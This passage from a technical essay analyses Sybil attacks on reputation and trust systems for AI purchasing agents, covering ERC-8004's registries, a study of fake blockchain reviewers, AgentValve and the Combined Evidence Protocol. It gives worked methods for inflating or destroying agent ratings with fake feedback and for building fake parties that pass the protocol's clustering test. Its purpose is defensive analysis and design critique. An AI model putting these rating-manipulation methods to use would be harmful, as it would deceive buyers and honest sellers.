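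As with Cloudflare's certificates, a public log helps only if somebody watches it, and it doesn't show whether an entry is honest.

Requiring merchants to deposit a stake deters cheating only if somebody can show which merchants are fake and take their deposits. If each merchant must deposit $100, an operator needs $5,000 to create fifty fake ones, but it gets the money back when it leaves. At 5% annual interest, a month's deception costs about $21. A scheme can instead give each party influence in proportion to its deposit. Splitting $5,000 among fifty names then brings no advantage, but a rich participant can outvote everyone else, as UMA's large token holders can.

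Proof of personhood tries to give each person exactly one credential, for instance by scanning irises. Some systems have people attend meetings held at the same time, because nobody can be in two places at once. This uses Douceur's exception for simultaneous tests. The method suits votes by individuals but works less well for Anna's merchants, because a firm with 500 employees could obtain 500 credentials, and people can rent theirs out.

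An endorsement graph records who vouches for whom. Fake identities can vouch for one another freely but find it harder to get endorsements from honest strangers, so a large group with few links to everyone else looks suspicious. A community of honest traders who deal mainly with each other looks suspicious for the same reason. The Combined Evidence Protocol includes a test for clusters of related organisations, and AgentValve, a payment protocol, uses a graph to limit losses without trying to identify the fakes.

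### ERC-8004's three registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for an open registry of agents. Its contracts (programs on the ledger) went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agent identities had been registered in blockchain-based AI markets by October.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and records its owner. The number points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other software can reach it. Each entry is a non-fungible token, a unique digital item that the owner can sell. Feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a buyer also acquires the agent's past ratings. A relying party should therefore check when an agent's ownership last changed.

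The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. In the first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the ledger recorded only that an agent had authorised a client to give feedback, and the client kept the rating in its own file. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site put a score from 0 to 100 on the ledger and still required the agent's signed authorisation.

The version in use has neither restriction, as Xiong, Li and colleagues explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). Any account except the agent's owner or authorised operator can leave feedback, and the value can be any number between $-10^{38}$ and $10^{38}$. Dropping the authorisation means that an agent can't silence an unhappy customer, but it also lets strangers who never dealt with the agent damage its score. Neither design stops an operator from praising its agent through wallets that nobody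 connects with it. (A wallet here is an account on the ledger, controlled by a key.)

The Validation Registry is meant for checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and publishes a link to the data, usually with a hash of the data. The validator responds with a score from 0 to 100 and may use any method of checking the computation, such as re-execution or trusted hardware. Since the owner or operator chooses the validator, a score of 100 from an unknown validator is no better evidence than positive feedback from an unknown wallet. The standard leaves it to each validation service to pay validators and punish bad ones.

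This third registry was missing from the main networks in spring 2026. At the end of April, Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* listed the registry as "not deployed" on all fifteen main networks it covered, although the registry was running on test networks. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment on a main network up to 13 May, and their October revision reports none either. The official contracts repository added the network 0G in June, but 0G Labs (2026) published addresses only for the Identity and Reputation registries. The third registry may have been deployed elsewhere since May, so a designer who wants paid checkers to publish their findings in it should first check whether the contract exists on the intended network.

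### Who had registered by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the launch of the contracts to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
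| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

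The study's summary describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a "live" service endpoint, an address where other software can reach the agent. But the study counted files that declare a service, whether or not anything answers at the address, so the share of working agents could be lower. It could also be somewhat higher, because the researchers accepted a file only if one field exactly matched the standard's wording. A quarter of the agents on Base had files that failed this test, and some of those agents may still work.

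The number of registrations is a poor measure of the number of agents operating. A single template, describing an AI trading agent that works on several blockchains, accounts for 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. Few owners return to fill in an empty entry. Of the Ethereum agents that were registered without a link to a file and later got one, 92% got it within a day.

Bulk registration can be legitimate. One account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, as a company might when it sets up accounts for its customers. Reserving an identity before the agent is ready is also legitimate, but the registry doesn't distinguish a reservation from a working agent.

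### Ratings on different scales, from reviewers who may never have bought anything

An average score is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing. ERC-8004 lets reviewers label a rating with any tag, and its examples range from star ratings to response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these were labelled as revenues.

Filtering by tag doesn't solve the problem. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gave an agent 5 out of 5 and another gave it 100 out of 100, its average would be 52.5.

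If the scores measured quality, an agent that scored well on one chain should usually score well on another. But the correlation between agents' scores on two chains was 0.05 for the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base, both too weak to distinguish from chance.

Reviewers also rarely offer evidence that they dealt with the agent. A feedback record can link to a file with a payment reference or a task number, but the contract doesn't require or check either one. Among the records whose files the researchers could retrieve, 95.4% on Ethereum, 100% on BSC and 98.7% on Base had neither.

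Honest customers might have left out the evidence, so the researchers also looked at payments. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent USDC by the type of transfer that x402 uses, and they wrote 94.9% of the feedback. This rules out x402 payments in USDC from those wallets. Most feedback therefore lacks evidence of a transaction, but these reviewers could still have made an ordinary transfer, paid in another currency, paid from a different wallet, or used a free service.

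### What it takes to move a score

Suppose Anna's agent considers only shops whose average rating is at least 90. A shop has $n$ ratings with a mean of $m$, and its owner wants the mean to reach a target $\tau$. With no useful limit on the size of a rating, one fake is enough. Its value must be

$$v^* = (n+1)\,\tau - n\,m.$$

If the shop has 20 ratings averaging 60, a fake rating of $21 \times 90 - 20 \times 60 = 690$ raises the mean to $(1{,}200 + 690)/21 = 90$.

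A competitor can use the same formula to ruin a good score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its mean to zero. Additional honest ratings don't protect it, because the attacker can always submit a more negative number.

Capping each rating at 100 prevents this, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from submitting many ratings. If the maximum is $V$, the number of maximal ratings needed is

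$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n\,(\tau - m)}{V - \tau} \right\rceil.$$

The same shop needs $20 \times 30 / 10 = 60$ fake ratings, each with a score of 100, which bring its average to $7{,}200/80 = 90$ when combined with the 20 real ones. At the median fee on Base, all 60 cost about 16 cents. Most agents need far fewer because they have so few ratings. For an agent with four ratings averaging 88, the formula gives 0.8, so one fake rating is enough. The researchers found that one was also enough for the median rated agent on each chain.

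Pulling a score below a high threshold takes fewer ratings than pushing one above it. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 95 falls below 90 after 56 ratings of zero, which together cost about 15 cents.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with the money agents receive. The median agent on Base to which they could attribute any x402 payments had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of one rating. But an agent's past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, since raising a shop's score from 88 to 90 doesn't automatically earn it another 70 cents. The comparison is more useful as a warning about large purchases, because the fee for a fake rating is the same whether the customer is about to spend 70 cents or $7,000.

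The median (the middle rating) would summarize ratings better than the mean, because one absurd value hardly changes it. It still fails once fake ratings outnumber real ones. An attacker would need 1,553 fake ratings to control the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings. These would cost about $4.20 on Base, plus the cost of funding extra wallets if the scheme counted only one rating per wallet.

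### Flagging wallets that share a first funder

A new wallet needs a little of the chain's currency before it can pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's first funds came from. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to the same family, with A at the root. Reviewers in the same family count as one suspected campaign, even if they are on different chains. This rule produced the figures of 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6%.

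Anyone can repeat the rule on public data and flag the same wallets, but the flags can still be wrong. Suppose two strangers, Ben and Carla, each open an account at the same cryptocurrency exchange and withdraw money to a new wallet. Exchanges commonly pay customers from a small number of wallets, so Ben and Carla may well have the same first funder. If they do, and both later review agents, the rule treats them as a single campaign. The same could happen to customers of a platform that gives each new user a dollar to get started.

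The researchers exclude funders that are smart contracts because they consider them infrastructure. But an exchange's payout wallet is often an ordinary account controlled by a key, and they don't describe a similar exclusion for exchanges. The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers under suspicion. The researchers sometimes use similarly cautious language, such as "candidate" groups, but in their summary they write that the reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

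The records that cite payments give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 feedback records claimed proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them. 669 of the 770 cite a reference matching a real x402 payment on the ledger, so at least 612 flagged records cite real payments. The campaigns may have paid themselves or copied other people's references, but the rule may also have flagged paying customers whose wallets were funded from the same source.

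The researchers support the rule mainly by pointing to how the groups behaved. On BSC, 20 reviewer wallets funded by a single wallet wrote about three quarters of all the feedback on the chain. Their 21,863 records covered 312 agents, and 73% of the scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. Ordinary exchange customers are unlikely to produce either pattern by chance.

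On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. This is the clearest campaign, but the first-funder rule doesn't count it because the money passed through a smart contract. The researchers found it by tracing the contract's payments back to the account that had ordered them. The rule can therefore miss fake reviewers as well as wrongly flag honest ones.

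A designer could reduce both errors by removing known exchange wallets, tracing payments through contracts, and flagging a group only if its members also behave alike. Publishing the results with and without each change would show how much that change affects them.

Removing the flagged feedback leaves many agents with no score. The table gives the shares from the study's summary and appendix, while the main text gives slightly different ones, 15.5% on Ethereum, 72.3% on BSC and 89.4% on Base. Among Ethereum agents that kept some feedback, the flagged records had raised the median score by 7 points according to the main text and 11 according to the appendix. On BSC they had lowered scores by roughly 10 points, so not all of this feedback was meant to raise scores. Much of it looks like ratings that software filled in automatically.

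### Whose job is the scoring?

ERC-8004's designers never presented a raw average of ratings as a safe measure. De Rossi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scoring would probably happen outside the ledger, and the later draft warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It says the protocol contributes by making signals public in a common format, which others can use to build reputation systems. In the deployed version, the function that calculates an average requires the caller to specify whose ratings to include. If Anna's software includes only five reviewers she knows, ratings from a thousand new wallets can't change the result.

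This is a fair defence of the standard, and it limits what the two formulas show, since the attacks work only if the caller's list includes the attacker's wallets. But Anna then needs a list of good reviewers, which is the problem she started with. Xiong and colleagues reply that the promised system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet, and that outside services start from the same feedback. One such service, Helixa, ignores the average on the ledger and computes its own score from 0 to 100, but this helps only people who use Helixa. Scoring services also can't recover evidence of a purchase if the record doesn't contain any.

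The researchers disclosed their findings to the standard's proposers and revised the study after hearing from them. They make these recommendations for the next version:

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide inactive entries from searches.
- Give each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software knows whether higher is better.
- Replace the plain mean with a median or trimmed mean, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent up to 1,181 times.
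- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that the protocol can verify, or at least show separately how many ratings have such evidence.
- Make influence more expensive as more money depends on it, for example through deposits that a reviewer can lose in a dispute.
- Supply a standard Sybil filter, with limits on the influence of wallets that share a funder.
- Postpone carrying scores from one chain to another until each chain's scores are reliable.

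The common units and permitted ranges would be easy to adopt and would prevent the single-rating attack. Like the detection rule, the limit per funder could silence honest customers of a large exchange.

Verified payments would give only limited protection against fake reviews. A shop's owner can pay the shop $10 from a second wallet, leave a perfect review, and send the money back to that wallet for the next review. The payment is real and the protocol can verify it, but the owner loses only the fees. A payment is evidence that a reviewer is independent only if the money leaves the reviewer's control.

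### Limiting what fake identities can take

AgentValve is designed on the assumption that fake identities will get in, so it limits how much they can extract. It represents trust as a network of one-way links. Each link's capacity is the amount of trust, in dollars, that one agent extends to another. A payment goes ahead only if the links between buyer and seller have enough unused capacity for it.

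Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with two honest agents, A and C, and a cheat, B, who creates extra identities. Two links lead from the honest agents to B's side, each with a capacity of 10. Suppose that A is Anna's agent and that C belongs to another honest firm, with these links:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| A to B | $10 |
| C to B | $10 |
| A to C | $30 |
| Between any two of B's identities | $1,000 |

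B's identity B3 offers Anna's agent a $15 keyboard. The direct route, A to B to B3, can support $10. The other $5 goes from A to C to B to B3. The contract reserves these amounts and transfers the $15. This leaves only $5 of capacity from the honest agents to B's side, so if C tries to buy something for $8 from B4, the contract rejects the purchase.

If the keyboard arrives and Anna's agent leaves positive or neutral feedback, the contract frees the $15 of capacity for other purchases. If B sends nothing and the agent complains, that capacity is gone for good. Anna doesn't get her money back, but B's identities can take at most $5 more from the two firms unless somebody extends new trust to them. In total they can take

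$$10 + 10 = 20 \text{ dollars}.$$

Every route from an honest agent to B's side crosses one of the two links. Even if B creates 10,000 more identities, has them praise each other and sets the capacities between them to a million dollars, the total stays at $20. In a system based on average ratings, the same 10,000 identities could persuade Anna's agent to spend any amount.

The limit applies to fake identities and doesn't protect against a seller who earns trust before cheating. If B delivers good keyboards for a year, honest agents may trust B with hundreds of dollars, and B can then take all of it at once. Anna also relies on C's judgement for part of the payment, even though Anna loses the money if C is wrong.

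A malicious buyer could attack in the opposite direction by paying through honest agents and then complaining about good service, which would destroy trust that other people need. AgentValve makes this cost something. An attacker can gain capacity into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers and giving them positive feedback. Each route also has a maximum number of links, $H_{\max}$. If the attacker's side has paid $P$ dollars to honest sellers in total, it can destroy at most

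$$(H_{\max} - 1)\,P$$

of the capacity between honest agents. With a limit of four links, $100 of purchases can destroy up to $300 of capacity. The attacker also keeps whatever it bought for the $100, so the attack may cost less than that amount suggests.

The researchers tested a prototype on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, with artificial payments. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. In tests designed to destroy as much capacity as possible, the damage reached the theoretical maximum but didn't exceed it. These results show that the program enforces its limits, but a designer would also want to know how often honest payments fail for lack of capacity, which depends on how freely real firms extend trust.

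Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. That is reasonable for a $35 box of pens but would be 13% to 70% of a typical $0.30 transaction between agents. Other software finds a route and the contract checks it, because searching a large network on a blockchain would cost too much. Storing only a short commitment to each reservation reduced the cost of approval by up to 40.8%.

Douceur's result still applies to AgentValve. The design starts with a set of agents called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest and which somebody has to choose. A new seller can get its first incoming link by paying a fee to one of these roots. An attacker can therefore buy more capacity but can't create it for free, so the protection depends on how the fee compares with the amount of trust it buys.

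The same method could apply to the fifty merchants who confirm that Anna's agent paid in full. SumUp, an earlier system, used a trust network to limit votes instead of payments. Suppose each link from an established merchant to a newcomer can carry one confirmation. If only three of these links lead to merchants the operator invented, at most three of the invented confirmations count. Confirmations from real merchants whom nobody has endorsed yet would not count either, so a new agent with honest but little-known customers might take months to reach fifty confirmations.

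## Testing a complete scheme: the Combined Evidence Protocol

Suppose twelve stationery shops run a joint gateway for purchasing agents. The shops are competitors and don't trust one another to run the gateway fairly, so they sign a charter setting out which agents to admit. Kroehl designed the Combined Evidence Protocol (CEP) for groups like this. CEP takes data about the organisations that follow a shared set of rules, which he calls relying parties, and computes a single yes or no. He claims in his abstract that anyone can use it to check whether the owner of a boundary (here, the gateway) followed its own admission rules.

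The shops are fictional. The worked examples about them apply Kroehl's published thresholds, but the calculations are not his.

### Five conditions that must all hold

| Condition | What must be true | Test value | Target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock, $T$ | This much time has passed since anchoring, and no qualified party has objected | 31 days | 31 days |
| Number, $N$ | At least this many relying parties pass the filters | 11 | 101 |
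| Clusters, $K$ | They form at least this many independent groups | 3 | 4 |
| Actor cap, $X$ | No party holds more than this share of the total voting weight | 10% | 10% |
| Cluster cap, $Y$ | No cluster holds more than this share | "≥ 34 %" | 33% |

The test values are for demonstrating the mechanism on a test network, and the target values are for live use.

Kroehl combines five conditions because a single threshold is easy to beat. If the only requirement were 101 names, someone could invent them. Under CEP, that person must also get the names past a filter for fake identities, spread them over several clusters and keep each one below the caps, and the public has 31 days to object. These conditions make a false "yes" harder to produce, but they also make any "yes" easy to block, since one objection or one honest shop with 10.1% of the weight is enough.

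Kroehl wants the calculation to outlast any single person, ledger or running service, and MolTrust's specification is written for a ten-year horizon. But one company currently runs the registry, and all the document anchors listed on MolTrust's *Publication Integrity* page are on a single ledger, Base.

### The clock and the veto

Kroehl's program first reads three values from a ledger: a Merkle root, the address of the data, and the time of the entry. It then downloads the data, recomputes the root from it, and stops if the two roots differ.

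The program then checks whether 31 days have passed. In Kroehl's text, the count starts when somebody fixes and anchors the thresholds, but his program starts it at the ledger entry that contains the root of the data. The program also searches those data for objections. If one of the shops objects on day 10, its objection can't be in data that the operator committed to on day 0. To include it, the operator would have to publish new data with a new root, which would restart the count. If the operator does nothing, the program finds no objections and the time lock opens on day 31.

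Neither the paper nor version 0.9 of the specification explains how to file a veto or who must include it in the data. A designer could fix this by having objectors post signed vetoes to a separate place on the ledger that the program reads for the whole 31 days.

The program accepts the anchor from "any chain", but entries on different ledgers will have slightly different times, so two honest checkers could disagree for a while on the last day. An operator could also anchor different data on each ledger. The scheme needs a rule such as "use the latest entry, and fail if the roots differ".

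A single qualified veto blocks the result, and the program cannot override it or let it expire. To qualify, the objector only has to pass the Sybil filter, so whoever runs the filter can cancel an objection by failing the party that made it.

### Why eleven shops in three clusters fail

After the time lock, the program makes a list $Q$ of the relying parties that are active, have a high enough trust score and pass the Sybil filter. Each party $i$ has a voting weight $w_i$, and the total is $W$. The two caps are

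$$\frac{\max_{i \in Q} w_i}{W} \le X, \qquad \frac{\max_{c} \sum_{i \in c} w_i}{W} \le Y,$$

where $c$ runs over the clusters.

Suppose the test's minimum of eleven shops qualify, and they form the minimum of three clusters. At least one cluster has no more than three shops, because three clusters of four would need twelve. With a 10% cap on each shop, this cluster holds at most 30% of the weight. The other two share at least 70%, so one of them holds at least 35%. If $Y$ is 34%, the test fails whatever the weights are.

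Twelve shops with equal weights pass if they form three clusters of four, since each shop has 8.3% of the weight and each cluster has 33.3%. If a thirteenth shop with the same weight joins one of the clusters, that cluster has five of the thirteen shops, or 38.5% of the weight, and the test fails again. Eleven equal shops can pass if they form three clusters of three and one of two, since the largest clusters then have 27.3% each.

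Kroehl writes that both sets of thresholds are structurally satisfiable because $Y \ge 1/K$. Some group of parties can indeed satisfy each set, but the smallest group the test seems to allow can never pass. The inequality doesn't show this because it leaves out the actor cap and the number of parties.

The sign in "≥ 34 %" makes this harder to judge, because a maximum is normally written without one. Taken literally, it requires the largest cluster to hold at least 34%, which contradicts the program. It may mean a cap of 34%, which is just above a third. It may also mean that whoever runs the test can choose any cap of 34% or more, such as 37%, which would let eleven equal shops in three clusters pass. Kroehl's explanation of the inequality repeats "Y ≥ 34%", which slightly favours this last reading. But two checkers could then use different caps and get different answers, so he should publish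 one number.

The five conditions also overlap. A 33% cap on each cluster's share already requires at least four clusters, because three could hold only 99% between them, so requiring four clusters adds nothing. Likewise, requiring three clusters adds nothing to a 34% cap. The 10% actor cap already requires at least ten parties, so the test value of eleven raises the minimum by only one.

The target of 101 parties adds something, but it covers only the number of parties, not their weight. Ten parties could each hold 9.9% of the weight while the other 91 shared the remaining 1%. Whether this can happen depends on the scheme's rule for assigning weights, which MolTrust hasn't published.

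Kroehl chose the number of clusters by analogy with computer networks that keep working with $f$ faulty members if they have at least $3f+1$ members in total. Four clusters would then tolerate one that an attacker has captured. He rightly calls this a heuristic and not a guarantee. The networks keep working because the honest members outvote the faulty ones, but clusters in CEP don't vote, and any qualified member of the captured cluster can veto the result.

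### Who counts as independent

Kroehl doesn't let organisations declare themselves independent. The program compares who has endorsed them. If $E_i$ is the set of endorsers of party $i$, the Jaccard similarity of two parties is the number of endorsers they share divided by the number they have in total:

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|E_i \cap E_j|}{|E_i \cup E_j|}.$$

The program divides the number of endorsers two parties share by the number of distinct endorsers they have between them, and puts both parties in one cluster if the result is above 0.8. Two shops with ten endorsers each merge if they share nine ($9/11 \approx 0.82$) but count as independent if they share eight ($8/12 \approx 0.67$). If A merges with B and B merges with C, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and C share too few endorsers to merge directly.

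An honest consortium can fail the test. Suppose each of the twelve shops endorses all the others. Every shop then has eleven endorsers, and any two shops share ten of them, so their similarity is $10/12 \approx 0.83$. All twelve merge into one cluster with 100% of the weight. For a group of $n$ members who all endorse one another, the similarity is $(n-2)/n$, so every such group with more than ten members fails. Kroehl designed CEP for equal partners under a common charter, who seem especially likely to all endorse one another.

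A cheat can pass the same cluster test with only fifteen endorsers. The cheat numbers them from 0 to 14 and gives each fake relying party a different group of ten, using only groups whose numbers add up to the same remainder when divided by 15. Swapping one endorser for another would change the remainder, so any two of these groups share at most eight endorsers and count as independent. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten endorsers from fifteen and only fifteen possible remainders, so at least one remainder has 201 or more groups, which is more than enough for 101 fake parties in 101 separate clusters. The fakes would still need adequate trust scores and would have to pass the rest of the Sybil filter.

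Kroehl (2026) concedes in *Sybil-Resistance Methodology Note* that the comparison is a coarse detector for unsophisticated attacks and misses an attacker who gives each fake identity a different set of endorsers. The example with fifteen endorsers shows that the sets don't even have to be very different.

The calculation itself is also unclear. The June paper calls the measure "reciprocal Jaccard", but the specification and the methodology note define only the ordinary version, which is already the same in both directions. "Reciprocal" could mean measuring the overlap from each side separately, in which case two shops that each have ten endorsers and share eight of them would be exactly at the 80% threshold in both directions. The note says that the reference software requires more than 0.8, but that software which also accepts exactly 0.8 is compatible with the specification. Under the ordinary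 definition, a shop endorsed by A, B, C and D and another endorsed by A, B, C, D and E have a similarity of exactly 0.8, so one compatible program would merge them and another would not.

That could change the final answer. The eleven equal shops in four clusters pass, with the largest cluster holding $3/11$, or 27.3%. If one borderline pair joins two clusters of three, the merged cluster holds $6/11$, or 54.5%, and the test fails.

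### Tracing each input to its source

The table tests Kroehl's claim that every input comes from the anchored data, by showing what an outsider could recompute from the published documents.

| Input | Where it comes from | Can an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, number, cluster count and actor cap | The anchored specification | Yes, these are fixed numbers |
| Cluster cap | The anchored specification | Yes for the target; the test value is ambiguous |
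| Minimum trust score | A threshold in Kroehl's program | No, neither table of thresholds gives a value |
| Voting weights | MolTrust's internal CEP-3 Threshold Specification | No |
| Endorsements | Signed by the endorsers and listed in MolTrust's registry | The signatures, but not whether the list is complete |
| Trust scores | Endorsements, interaction records and starting scores in the registry | Only in part, because the published formulas conflict |
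| Result of the Sybil filter | Registry rules, violation records and reviews by the operator | Not fully |
| Vetoes | The committed data | No, there is no published filing procedure |
| Whether a party is active | A registry of relying parties that MolTrust has yet to build | No |

The trust score is the most complicated input. The June specification adds 60% of a score based on endorsements, 30% of the endorsers' average score and 10% of a bonus for working in several fields. It then adds points for recorded interactions and subtracts a penalty for resembling another agent too closely. Kroehl's April note describes the rules the live registry then used, some of which differ from the specification's. MolTrust's *The Problem With Single-Vertical Trust*, a blog post, gives yet another rule for interactions.

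| Part of the score | June specification | Another published version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if two agents have the same four endorsers | 6 points | 40 points, in Kroehl's note |
| Bonus for working in three fields | 1.5 points | 3 points, in Kroehl's note |
| Bonus for five interactions signed by both sides | 2.5 points | 10 points, in MolTrust's blog post |
| Time until an endorsement loses half its value | About 139 days, from the formula | 90 days, elsewhere in the same specification |

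An agent with 65 points before the penalty would have 59 under the specification and 25 under the note. If the minimum score were 40, only a checker following the specification would count the agent.

Kroehl's note says the specification takes precedence if the two conflict, but a checker who follows the specification may fail to reproduce the registry's scores. The specification also describes its scoring model as optional, so another registry could use a different one and still conform. Scores also depend on one another, because an endorser with a high score raises the scores of those it endorses, and the specification doesn't give an order for computing them.

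Some of the scores depend directly on MolTrust's decisions. The operator can give agents a starting weight, which fades over time. Kroehl's note also lists five "seed agents" with guaranteed minimum scores ranging from 60 to 85, because a new registry needs some trusted members to begin with. Anyone who stole a seed agent's key would have a highly trusted identity until the operator revoked it. Kroehl says his claims about Sybil resistance depend on those keys staying safe.

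The Sybil filter requires two signatures on interaction records, penalises agents whose endorsements cover fewer than three fields of activity, and keeps a principal's violations on file when that principal registers a new agent. In the April note, though not in the June paper, Kroehl concedes that the two signatures add no protection when the same person controls both parties, which is how someone would run a group of fake agents.

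The requirement of three fields may not make cheating much harder either. The note counts fields that the registry tracks, such as travel and shopping. But under the June specification, anyone can invent a field without registering it, and that field counts as distinct in the diversity bonus. The specification also requires the operator to review suspicious clusters by hand. Nobody can recompute a manual review, although the operator could sign its decision and publish the evidence.

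To make CEP recomputable, MolTrust would need to publish one version of the scoring program, the weight formula, the minimum score and the filter, and commit to all of them before collecting any data. It should also publish an example with the correct answer, so programmers can test their own software.

### What a pass says about the gateway

Suppose the charter requires the shops to admit every agent that has a valid credential and a trust score of at least 60. Anna's agent has a valid credential and a score of 72, but the gateway rejects it because one of the shops dislikes its operator. The twelve shops still have equal weights and still form three clusters of four. CEP returns "yes" both before and after the refusal, because the program's inputs include neither the gateway's admission rules nor its decisions about applicants.

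The mismatch probably comes from the protocol's history. In the June specification, CEP stands for Combined *Enforcement* Protocol. MolTrust's evaluator signs its verdicts but doesn't yet block anything. Under the proposed CEP, it could start blocking once enough independent organisations had adopted the system and none of them dominated it. The five conditions make sense for that purpose, like a club's quorum rules. The later paper changed "Enforcement" to "Evidence" but kept the conditions and thresholds, and it still names the specification as the authoritative source.

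CEP looks strongest when combined with MolTrust's signed verdicts. Anyone with the right data can recompute a verdict to check whether a single decision followed the rules. CEP adds evidence that many independent organisations follow the same convention, so no single one could easily bend it to suit itself. Together, they would provide useful evidence about a consortium. But the gateway could refuse Anna's agent without requesting a verdict, and CEP wouldn't reveal that.

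In one narrow case, the program comes close to fulfilling the promise in the abstract. If the charter governs membership and admits exactly the organisations that are active, have the minimum score and pass the Sybil filter, then the list $Q$ shows which organisations should be members. An outsider could compare it with the actual membership. Kroehl's program doesn't make this comparison and uses $Q$ only to compute the five conditions.

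A direct test of admissions would be simpler than CEP. The gateway would log every application $i$, anchor the log and let anyone check that

$$\text{admitted}(i)=\text{rule}(i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each applicant would get a signed receipt on arrival. If the gateway left Anna's application out of the log, her operator could prove it with the receipt. The consortium could still use CEP to decide when its charter takes effect.

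MolTrust (2026) goes further in its blog post about the paper, saying the work makes an agent's conduct checkable. The signed records and verdicts may help with that, but none of the five conditions refers to anything an agent did.

### Erasing one of the shops

Permanent storage conflicts with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Kroehl's solution is to anchor keyed commitments to the relying parties' identifiers and keep the readable names in a database with restricted access. A plain hash of a shop's name would be as easy to guess as a hashed price, so a keyed commitment also takes in a secret key $k$. Kroehl doesn't specify the function, but a common choice is HMAC, a standard way to combine a hash function with a key:

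$$c=\text{HMAC}(k,\text{identifier}).$$

To erase a shop, the key's holder destroys the key. The commitment $c$ stays on the ledger, but without the key nobody can test whether it belongs to a particular shop. Each shop needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would erase every shop that used it.

Kroehl claims that this preserves both permanent verifiability and the right to be forgotten. Whether it does depends on what happens to the rest of the shop's data. One of the twelve shops might, for example, ask for erasure a year after the group passed the test.

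- If the operator keeps the shop's weight and endorsements under the anonymous code, everyone can still recompute the old result. But nobody can check any longer that the code belonged to a real shop, or that the operator didn't enter the same shop twice under different keys. The pattern of endorsements may also give the shop away, particularly in a group of twelve whose membership was public.
- If the operator deletes the weight and endorsements too, it can keep a hash of the missing entry so that the Merkle root still matches. A later checker then sees only eleven shops. They form clusters of four, four and three, and the largest holds 36.4%. A result that passed last year now fails with a cap of 34%.

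A scheme can therefore keep proof that the records haven't changed, but after a full erasure it may be impossible to repeat the calculation. Having several independent checkers sign the result while the data are still complete would help, though later readers would then be relying on those checkers' word.

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't cover most facts about an incorporated stationer, but it does matter for sole traders and for records that name employees. The law treats information as personal if somebody could reasonably use it, together with other information such as a key, to identify a person. European regulators have generally treated hashing, with or without a key, as disguising personal data rather than making them anonymous. A keyed commitment to a sole trader's name is therefore best treated as personal data while the key exists. Destroying the key makes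 the case for anonymity much stronger, but the endorsements may still identify the trader, and nobody can prove that no copy of the key was kept.

In its specification, MolTrust tells implementers not to anchor personal data or identifiers that can be linked directly to a person. It considers hashes of its own protocol documents compatible with the GDPR because they don't directly identify anyone, though it presents this as information, not legal advice. Its rules for violation records look harder to defend. These records are public and include the identifier of the principal behind the agent, and the registry may mark them as reversed but may never delete them. If the principal is a sole trader, that person might want a permanent public record of their misconduct erased.

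### Verifiers under contract

In the first stage of CEP, only verifiers who have signed data-processing agreements may see the data. They recompute the five conditions and report the result. The public can't repeat the check, so at this stage CEP relies on attestation, and the shops' customers must trust the verifiers.

Even a sceptic or a regulator would need a contract first. Kroehl doesn't say who chooses the verifiers, whether they may publish a failure, or what happens if they disagree. Under the GDPR, a data-processing agreement normally requires the processor to follow the instructions of whoever controls the data. That is awkward when the processor is a verifier who is supposed to catch the controller cheating.

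The contracts could at least limit this problem. They could give every consortium member and every rejected applicant the right to appoint a verifier, and allow all verifiers to publish their result and the reason for it. Each shop could also receive the key to its own commitment and a Merkle proof, so it could confirm that the data include the shop under the right name.

In the later stage, a zero-knowledge proof would show that someone had computed the conditions correctly, without revealing who the relying parties are. Comparing 101 parties with one another means checking 5,050 pairs, which takes far less computation than running a language model. Settling the scoring and filtering rules is harder, because a proof needs an exact program. The proof would not show that the endorsements or scores were honest. MolTrust has not yet built this stage.

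Kroehl says that an organisation joining years later would start from a recent reference point that it has reason to trust, rather than recompute the whole history. He lists how to provide that reference point as an open problem. If MolTrust provides it, the newcomer has to trust MolTrust about all the earlier history.

### Designed, but not in use

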